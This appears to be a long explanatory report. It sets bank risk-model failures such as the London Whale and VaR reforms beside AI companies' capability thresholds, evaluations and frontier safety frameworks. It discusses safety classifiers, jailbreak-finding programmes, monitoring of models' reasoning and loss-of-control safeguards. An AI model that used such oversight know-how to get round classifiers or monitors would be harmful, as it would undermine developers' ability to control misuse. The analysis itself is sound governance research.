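The new model's developer worked in the CIO alongside the traders whose risk it would measure. Development began in 2011, before the limit became a problem, and people in the CIO sincerely believed that the old model overstated their risk. So the evidence doesn't establish that anyone set out to produce a false number. But the CIO wanted a lower VaR and pressed for quick approval, and an error that doubled the figure would surely have received more attention than one that halved it.

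The change needed approval from a separate model review group, which gave it after limited testing. The CIO also had its own risk managers, but the task force found that some did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The CIO's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions. The bank's most senior executives had already agreed to raise the limit. The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received reports that showed the breaches but failed to follow up on them.

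The CIO had other limits besides VaR, and the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of its risk limits and warning levels between January and April. One limit capped how much the portfolio would gain or lose from a small change in the cost of insuring against default. The CIO exceeded it by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Managers responded by raising limits, disputing the measures or letting the breaches continue.

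The most striking warning came from a newer measure. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee had introduced a separate capital charge for portfolios like this one, based on an estimate of the worst loss in a year. That estimate rose from about $2 billion at the start of January to $6.3 billion by late February. A senior CIO risk manager thought the new figures looked like "garbage". The eventual loss was close to the estimate, but one match is weak evidence for a model of events that are supposed to happen once in a thousand years. The tripling in two months was better evidence, because even a manager who distrusted the level could have asked what had changed, as Danielsson's risk manager would have done with Ann's VaR.

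The head of the CIO stopped the trading on 23 March, when losses were already mounting. By then some of the traders had been valuing their positions too favourably, and the bank later had to cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. Such valuations also weaken backtesting, because a loss that traders don't report can't count as an exception.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the unit's judgement, execution and escalation as "poor". The bank reported that it had replaced the managers responsible, taken back as much pay as its rules allowed from those most closely involved, and halved Dimon's pay to $11.5 million. The board asked for more systematic reports on how the bank approved models and how it responded to breaches of important limits. It also gave its risk committee a say in hiring or dismissing the chief risk officer. These changes addressed the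 part of the failure that a better formula would not have fixed, but they came a year too late to affect anyone's choices in January 2012.

### Stressed VaR

Regulators had started changing the formula before the London Whale case became public. *Risk Management and Regulation* recounts that critics had called the capital rules procyclical because requirements depended on current volatility, which amplified booms and slumps. In response, the Basel Committee added stressed VaR in July 2009. This measure applies the price movements of a past year of severe stress to the bank's present portfolio. Banks had to hold capital against both the ordinary and stressed VaR figures.

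Suppose a portfolio's one-day 99% VaR is $23 million in calm markets and $70 million in a crisis. With a multiplier of 3 and a ten-day horizon, the capital requirements would be as follows, once the averages fully reflect each VaR level.

| Markets | Capital under the 1996 formula | Capital with stressed VaR added |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | $221 million | $883 million |
| Crisis | $662 million | $1,324 million |

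The bank now holds four times as much capital in the calm period as it did under the old rule, and its requirement rises by half in the crisis instead of tripling, so it has less need to sell when everyone else is selling. But stressed VaR still relies on past data, and somebody has to choose which year to use. If a security did not exist in the last crisis, the bank must substitute the prices of something similar, much as UBS did when it treated its CDO tranches like top-rated bonds.

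### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall fills the other gap in VaR by accounting for the size of the losses beyond it. Here are ten days' losses on two portfolios, in millions of dollars, ordered by size.

| Portfolio | The ten losses | 80% VaR | Expected shortfall, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 30, 90 | 10 | 60 |

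With only ten days, an 80% VaR is easier to illustrate than a 99% one. It is $10 million for both portfolios, because only two losses in each are larger. Expected shortfall averages those two losses, which gives $13 million for A and $60 million for B. If B's worst loss were $180 million, its VaR would still be $10 million, but its expected shortfall would rise to $105 million. A trader can lower VaR by moving losses further into the tail, but this raises expected shortfall.

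The Basel Committee's new trading rules, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replace VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5% as the main basis for capital. If losses follow a bell curve, this equals 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 99% VaR. The change therefore raises capital requirements only slightly for a portfolio with ordinary risks, but greatly for one like B. Banks calculate expected shortfall for a period of stress, so it also replaces stressed VaR. They must also assume that some positions take up to 120 days to sell, whereas the 1996 rules assumed ten days for every position.

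A bank can still underestimate its expected shortfall, and its supervisor will find this harder to prove. A supervisor can check VaR by counting exceptions, the days when losses exceeded it, but expected shortfall is an average of rare losses and depends on how large each one was. The new rules therefore continue to test models by counting exceptions to VaR.

### Approval desk by desk

Under the 1996 rules, supervisors approved a bank's model largely as a whole. Good results on one desk could hide bad ones on another, and withdrawing approval from an entire bank was so drastic that the threat was hard to believe. The new rules let a supervisor withdraw approval from a single desk. The desk must then use a standard formula set by the regulators, which usually requires more capital.

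Each desk has to pass two tests. One compares the daily gains and losses implied by its risk model with those calculated by the bank's own pricing systems, to detect models that omit factors affecting the desk's results. The other is a backtest, which the desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions to a 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to a 97.5% VaR. These limits are generous, since a correct model would average 2.5 exceptions a year at 99% and about six at 97.5%. A desk whose losses exceeded its 99% VaR on an average of 4% of days would break the 12-exception limit in only about one year in five.

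The rules don't allow banks to use their own models for securitisations, including CDOs. After 2008 the Committee evidently decided that no test would be enough to justify using those models.

### Floors

The remaining reform limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. The bank calculates the requirement for its whole business twice, once with its own models and once with the standard formulas, and must hold at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard formulas require $100 million and the bank's models $50 million, it must hold $72.5 million. Once a bank is at this floor, lowering its estimates further doesn't reduce its requirement.

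Banks can still reduce their capital requirements by understating risk, as long as the result stays above the floor. Suppose an honest model would require $90 million. Understating the risk by 20%, as Begley and colleagues estimate for banks with low equity, would reduce this to $72 million, and the floor would raise it only to $72.5 million. The floor protects against extreme underestimates, whether they come from manipulation or a spreadsheet error. Its drawback is that once a bank reaches the floor, having lower risk doesn't reduce its requirement any further, so a bank whose risk really is low may decide to take more.

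### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Basel Committee can only ask countries to adopt its standards. It wanted the new trading rules in force by January 2023. Canada and Japan switched to them in 2024, but the three jurisdictions with the most important trading centres have not.

| | New trading rules | Floor on models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not in force; banks use VaR and stressed VaR | No 72.5% floor in force |
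| European Union | Due on 1 January 2027, after two postponements | In force since 2025, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Due on 1 January 2027, but a year later for banks' own models | Due on 1 January 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |

American regulators proposed their version in July 2023. Banks campaigned hard against the extra capital it would have required, and the regulators began redrafting it. American law sets a different floor for the largest banks, based on standard formulas, but its trading-risk calculation uses the same VaR models, so it does little to restrain them.

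The delay spread to the European Union and Britain. The European Commission postponed its trading rules so that European banks would not face stricter requirements than their American competitors, and the British authorities also cited uncertainty about what the United States would do. Fourteen years after the Committee said it wanted to replace VaR, the capital that most of the world's largest trading banks hold against market losses still depends on it.

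### Why banks still use VaR for daily limits

Banks need capital to cover a disaster, but they use daily limits to control how much each trader holds. To set those limits, a bank needs a figure it can calculate overnight for every desk, add up, and check against results within months. VaR meets these needs tolerably well for ordinary losses. Banks already have the systems to calculate it, and they need those systems anyway for backtesting under the new rules.

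Expected shortfall would also make an awkward daily limit because it responds to the largest losses in the sample, which is also why it makes a better basis for capital. If the $90 million loss in portfolio B became too old to count and a $20 million loss took its place, expected shortfall would fall from $60 million to $25 million, while VaR would stay at $10 million. Under the same expected shortfall limit, the trader could then more than double the position even though it was no safer. Banks that set limits this way need another control on the position that might lose $90 million, such as a stress test or a cap on its face value, and somebody outside the desk who can refuse to relax it.

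## How accurate have AI thresholds and risk estimates been?

AI companies cannot backtest their risk estimates the way banks backtest VaR, because the catastrophes that worry them have not happened. But researchers can check whether a model had the abilities the company thought it had. The company may have applied safeguards to a model that didn't need them, or applied them late, after the model had already had a dangerous ability for some time.

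OpenAI's alarm about Astra was well timed, because further tests soon confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Cyberattacks are the easiest danger to test, because an evaluator can tell a model to break into a browser and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can test in the same way whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so companies have to rely on indirect evidence.

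### Safeguards without proof of danger

Much of this evidence comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing problems in complicated laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their specialties.

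Such tests are more informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that can may still be little help to somebody with no laboratory experience. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 fell well short of the threshold for biological weapons, so it applied ASL-3 protections without having established that the model had crossed it.

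In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone were not enough to make a strong case that it was high. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer.

In the earlier example of a line at 100, test error turns the line into a zone of uncertainty. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the company can be 95% confident that a model is under the line only if it scores below about 84, and that it is over the line only if it scores above about 116. If each new model gains 10 points, about three models in a row will score in between. With a standard deviation of 20, the zone runs from 67 to 133 and will contain six or seven models.

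A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous needs a default. If it applies safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe, most of its mistakes will be false alarms, whereas if it waits until it can show that the model is dangerous, most will be late alarms. Anthropic chose the first default, which makes sense when a late alarm is much worse than a false one. If it is 50 times as bad, safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. Anthropic also reports that it could run ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. The default was less useful for persuading other companies or governments to act, because "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument.

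Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous. It says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

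The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

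Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Other outcomes favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had succeeded, they built a statistical model that combined the results from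 all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced between weeks two and eight that the models were helping. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

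The trial could easily have missed a large effect because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. This matters for any framework that defines its threshold as a certain amount of uplift. If the threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate, and 6% succeed with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, and it would have to be repeated for the next model.

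Later models could also help more than those of mid-2025. The participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles, and newer systems make fewer mistakes with them. People are also getting better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But their study supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate, somewhat simplified tasks, so a real project would be harder.

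The trial is modest evidence that Anthropic raised the alarm early for Claude Opus 4. The AI group had access to the model without its usual safeguards and did not do much better than the control group. But being early is a fairly minor mistake when safeguards take a long time to build and a better model is only months away.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the researchers asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to predict them. The researchers also made their own assumptions when deciding how many participants they needed.

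| | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial tests these forecasts much more strongly than it tests the uplift itself. If each person in the AI group had had a 27% chance of success, about 21 of the 77 would have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer would have been below one in 10,000. The forecasters underestimated how hard the work was for a novice even with AI. Laboratory experience didn't help them either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology.

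After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that this chance would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. So they do not expect the risk to rise in proportion to uplift in the laboratory.

The institute had asked about harm more directly in 2025. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

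The study presented these abilities as hypothetical, but AI was already close to at least one of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 beat 94% of individual experts. That is not quite the same as matching a top team, but it is close enough that treating the higher estimate as a concern for the distant future was a mistake. The 1.5% figure is hard to check against experience, because several years without such an epidemic would be likely at either rate.

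Forecasters may therefore underestimate how soon a model will pass a test and also overestimate how much that model will help people. Most participants in the trial failed even though they could use o3. This doesn't refute the 1.5% estimate, because the trial tested novices, and the people most likely to cause an epidemic may not be novices. Hong and colleagues point out that trained scientists can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so the same model may help them more.

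### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

An expert who estimates the chance of an epidemic combines many judgements into one number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break such estimates into smaller parts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed their method mainly on cyberattacks but also intend it for biological weapons and loss of control.

The method has six steps. The modellers choose a scenario, defined by who attacks, what they attack and how. They divide it into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Next they estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its score on a benchmark. Experts estimate how a model with a given score would change each of these quantities. Finally, a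 computer combines the estimates.

In an invented example, criminals break into companies' computers and demand a ransom. To succeed, they must get in, spread through the network and obtain payment. Without AI, their chances of completing these steps are 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. Experts believe that a model with a certain test score would raise the chances to 60%, 50% and 30%, so 9% of attempts would succeed.

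| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 9% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Yearly damage | $100 million | $324 million |

The damage more than triples, although the experts raised no single estimate by more than half except the overall chance of success, which is the product of three smaller increases. A capability threshold applied to each stage separately could miss this increase. The calculation also shows where a safeguard would reduce the damage most. For example, if the company could stop the model from increasing the number of attempts, the damage would fall from $324 million to $216 million.

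The experts are unsure about every figure, so Murray and colleagues ask them for a most likely value and a range. A computer then picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range for the total. Suppose that in the case with AI, the experts are 90% confident that each of the four main figures lies between one-third and three times their central estimate. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for yearly damage will be about $36 million to $2.9 billion. If experts who are too high on one figure tend to be too high on all of them, the range will be about $4 million to $26 billion.

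In this example, the chance of exceeding a regulator's $1 billion limit is about 4% without AI and 20% with it, assuming that the experts' errors are independent and the logarithms of the figures follow a bell curve. If the errors all go in the same direction, the chance with AI is about 34%. A regulator that permitted a 25% chance would therefore allow the model under the first assumption and forbid it under the second, and nobody can easily check how the errors are related.

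Murray and colleagues use a procedure in which experts make their own estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make the range of estimates too narrow. After the forecasters of the laboratory trial learned its results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together. That agreement may come partly from better information and partly from reluctance to disagree with the group. A whole group can also be far from the truth, as these forecasters were about the trial's results.

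The link between the test score and the other figures is the most doubtful part of the method. In the biological case, a modeller in early 2025 might reasonably have assumed that a model with o3's virology score would greatly improve a novice's chances. The trial would have shown that this estimate was probably too high, and the modeller could have changed only that figure. Murray and colleagues see this as a major advantage of numbers over words. If a company predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the company has to explain why, whereas a prediction that a model will "significantly" help attackers is much harder to prove wrong.

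### Asking the staff

Automated research should be easier to measure than biological risk because it takes place inside the company. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6.

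METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, reviewed this argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR objected to the survey's small number of respondents, its coarse answer options, and the way it framed the questions. METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

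One missing answer matters more in a small survey than in a large one. If none of 20 randomly chosen researchers believes that a model could replace them, the share of all researchers who believe it could still be as high as 14%. If one of the 20 does, the share could be above 20%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it would not correct an error that most of the staff shared, such as overrating a tool they enjoy using or underrating one that threatens their jobs.

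On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It came to agree because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. This is a little like backtesting, and it works if the model turns out to be harmless, but if the model were dangerous, the evidence would arrive too late.

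METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all of that research itself. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect this, even if everyone answered accurately.

### When the tests become too easy

A model's time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI ability, is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated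 AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would make the model hardly better than its predecessor, while the high end would mean it had already far exceeded the forecast for December. The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks. Only the longest tasks could still distinguish it from a stronger model, and METR had few of those and had to guess how long many of them would take a person.

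If a test has only five tasks that are hard enough to matter, a model that can do half of all such tasks will pass at least four of the five about 19% of the time. A much better model that can do 80% of such tasks will pass three or fewer about 26% of the time. Adding a hundred easy tasks would not help distinguish the models, because both would pass them all.

Choices in the analysis also matter more as the tests get easier for the best models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowers recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affects earlier models less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differed from each other, the models'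 time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The speed at which the time horizons were doubling changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

So METR's measure is better at showing how fast AI is improving than how capable a particular model is. Danielsson made a similar point about VaR, which he trusted more for comparing traders than for measuring their risk. But a capability threshold depends on how capable the model is. How much an error matters in practice depends on the pace of progress. The doubling time in METR's original chart was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, an error by a factor of 2.3 would trigger an alarm about five months early or late. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than a year of progress.

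METR had the same difficulty when it tested Anthropic's later models before release. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to find out what the model could not do, but it did too well for the tasks to show its limits. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. But METR needed more time, harder tasks and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

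By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and a few of METR's own tests. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text. Information from inside a company can be better than an easy test from outside, but relying on it gives the company more control over the errors. If Anthropic chose which benchmarks to run or which employee METR interviewed, METR could not remove any resulting bias by collecting more evidence chosen in the same way.

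METR's latest answer is to use harder and less tidy tasks. It published them in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these can still distinguish strong models from stronger ones, because no model is near the top score. But people have to judge the answers, which is slower than automatic marking and brings back some of the disagreement that a test is supposed to avoid.

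Such results also suggest that the older tests exaggerate how useful models are in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates derived from METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models might therefore cross a threshold set at a month-long time horizon on tidy software tasks while still struggling with real tasks that take a day.

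Anthropic's automated research threshold avoids that false alarm, because it can be reached through faster progress even if models still fail at many long tasks, but the alarm may come too late. At the beginning of November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's new estimate of the company's progress to argue that it already had. If Cotra is correct, AI crossed the threshold by speeding up researchers it could not yet replace, a possibility METR had said the February report overlooked. The report may well have been right that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

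## Have thresholds coordinated work inside and between AI companies?

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Keeping a classifier working takes many people besides the researchers who invent it. Engineers build it into the systems that serve customers and try to keep it fast and cheap to run. Other staff handle complaints when it blocks harmless questions, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms run the same checks.

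This description comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. According to GovAI, he led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy. Karnofsky believes that without a declared goal like ASL-3, some teams would have prioritized this work and others would not, leaving the protection weak because many things have to go right at once.

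ASL-3 gave busy teams with different managers the same target. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, followed decisions that affected the target and met regularly with people in many departments. The teams could work toward it without first agreeing that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, which Anthropic had not established. In May 2025 the company published a report on its safeguards. Karnofsky says that when staff later proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

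Karnofsky helped design the policy, so he has an interest in its success. His account also supports the change he led in 2026, from required safeguards towards public goals. But he is unsure whether the ASL-3 work to protect against this one kind of misuse deserved so much of the company's energy.

### A goal that staff understood differently

ASL-3 also required protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and here the results were more mixed. Karnofsky says this goal led Anthropic to make a concerted effort on security and to add staff and skills. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to copy out a very large file. He considers these limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a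 wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the data limits. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the wording so that the standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. It said that people were more likely to misuse the model through a jailbreak than by stealing it.

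The biology threshold could be vague without causing much trouble inside the company, because someone only had to announce that the safeguards were now due. The description of the safeguards had to be clearer, since hundreds of people were working from it. A shared goal also makes a poor choice of priorities more harmful, because everyone acts on it.

The next set of safeguards, ASL-4, did little to organise work. Anthropic had never defined it in detail, but staff took it to mean protection against government-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years without something close to a halt in development. Staff lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3 and had to choose between long shots and gradual improvement. Karnofsky concludes that a goal should be ambitious but achievable.

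Anthropic's current roadmap uses goals of this kind, and at least one has worked without a capability threshold. In February 2026 the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method that found jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after a comparison with programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. Still, a date and a public promise may have done much of what ASL-3 did, although the ASL-3 threshold also tied the start of the work to what the model could do.

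### Evidence from other companies

OpenAI's experience with Astra comes closest to an independent case. Within two weeks of announcing that the model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI described new work on the security of its research systems, on alignment, and on monitoring its models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the monitoring at about 20%. But the Hugging Face break-in also prompted this work, and a break-in can lead a company to act even if it has no safety framework.

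Outsiders also struggle to see who coordinates such work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, a month before the alarm over Astra. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Anthropic's account depends on an officer who can chase other departments, and few companies describe such a post. Researchers scored twelve frameworks on whether they provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic's got 75%, three others got 25%, and the median was zero.

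### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic's framework was the only one in September 2023. By early 2026, GovAI had counted eleven other companies with similar policies, and it says many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Anthropic had hoped for this and claims some of the credit. But the Seoul summit also pushed companies to publish frameworks, so it is unclear how many would have done so without Anthropic's example.

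The format then spread into law in California and New York and into the European Union's code of practice. Karnofsky argues that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does. This helps explain why the format spread but shared thresholds did not, since the leading companies already had frameworks but had never agreed on thresholds.

The companies therefore share a format but not a measure, and they even compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with that of the tools of 2021. Microsoft compares a model with the tools available now, including models that anyone can download. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 12% could with a model already on the internet, and 15% could with a new model. The new model triples the success rate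 compared with the tools of 2021, but raises it by only a quarter compared with the tools available now. Two companies could run the same trial, get the same result and reach opposite conclusions about whether their models need safeguards.

A shared format can also spread weaker standards between companies. GovAI worries that companies which copied Anthropic's framework will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the new reports and roadmap meant to compensate.

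### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much the twelve documents commit companies to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

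Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
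| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the median and ceiling columns roughly shows how much the companies' commitments differ. If all twelve had made the same commitments, the columns would match. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practices such as internal audit without waiting for better science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

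Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research directions instead of safeguards. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing the most important decisions, including whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

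The percentages depend on the scorers' judgement and on a model of good risk management that some of the scorers helped write. They rate written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. The findings about missing content are more reliable than the ranking, because a reader can check whether a framework names a risk officer or states a tolerable probability of harm.

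### The biology thresholds in 2025

The best evidence of coordination comes from mid-2025, when three companies had models near their biology thresholds. In May, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having reached the High level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early warning, which the company sets below the threshold, and released the model with additional safeguards.

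The companies worded their three thresholds differently and ran different tests, but they all treated doubt as a reason for caution. Like Schelling's rule of no poison gas, "act if you cannot rule it out" is simple enough for companies to follow without agreeing on how much uplift is too much. Anthropic says some other companies have built biological weapons classifiers similar to its own.

The companies might have behaved similarly without any frameworks. Their models reached similar abilities within a few months of each other, and all of them would have feared the same bad publicity. The frameworks probably added a requirement that somebody make a decision and explain it at a particular time. The safeguards also required a fairly small sacrifice, at least from Anthropic, so these cases give little evidence of what the companies would do if caution meant giving up an important product.

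### Competitor clauses

Several frameworks allow for rivals who may be less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations it counted compared their own models' risk with that of competitors' models, either explicitly or implicitly.

| Company and date | Provision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
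| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent ones; it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones; removed that September, but it may still relax security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
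| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm would not happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | Count the help a model gives beyond existing tools, which may include rivals' models |

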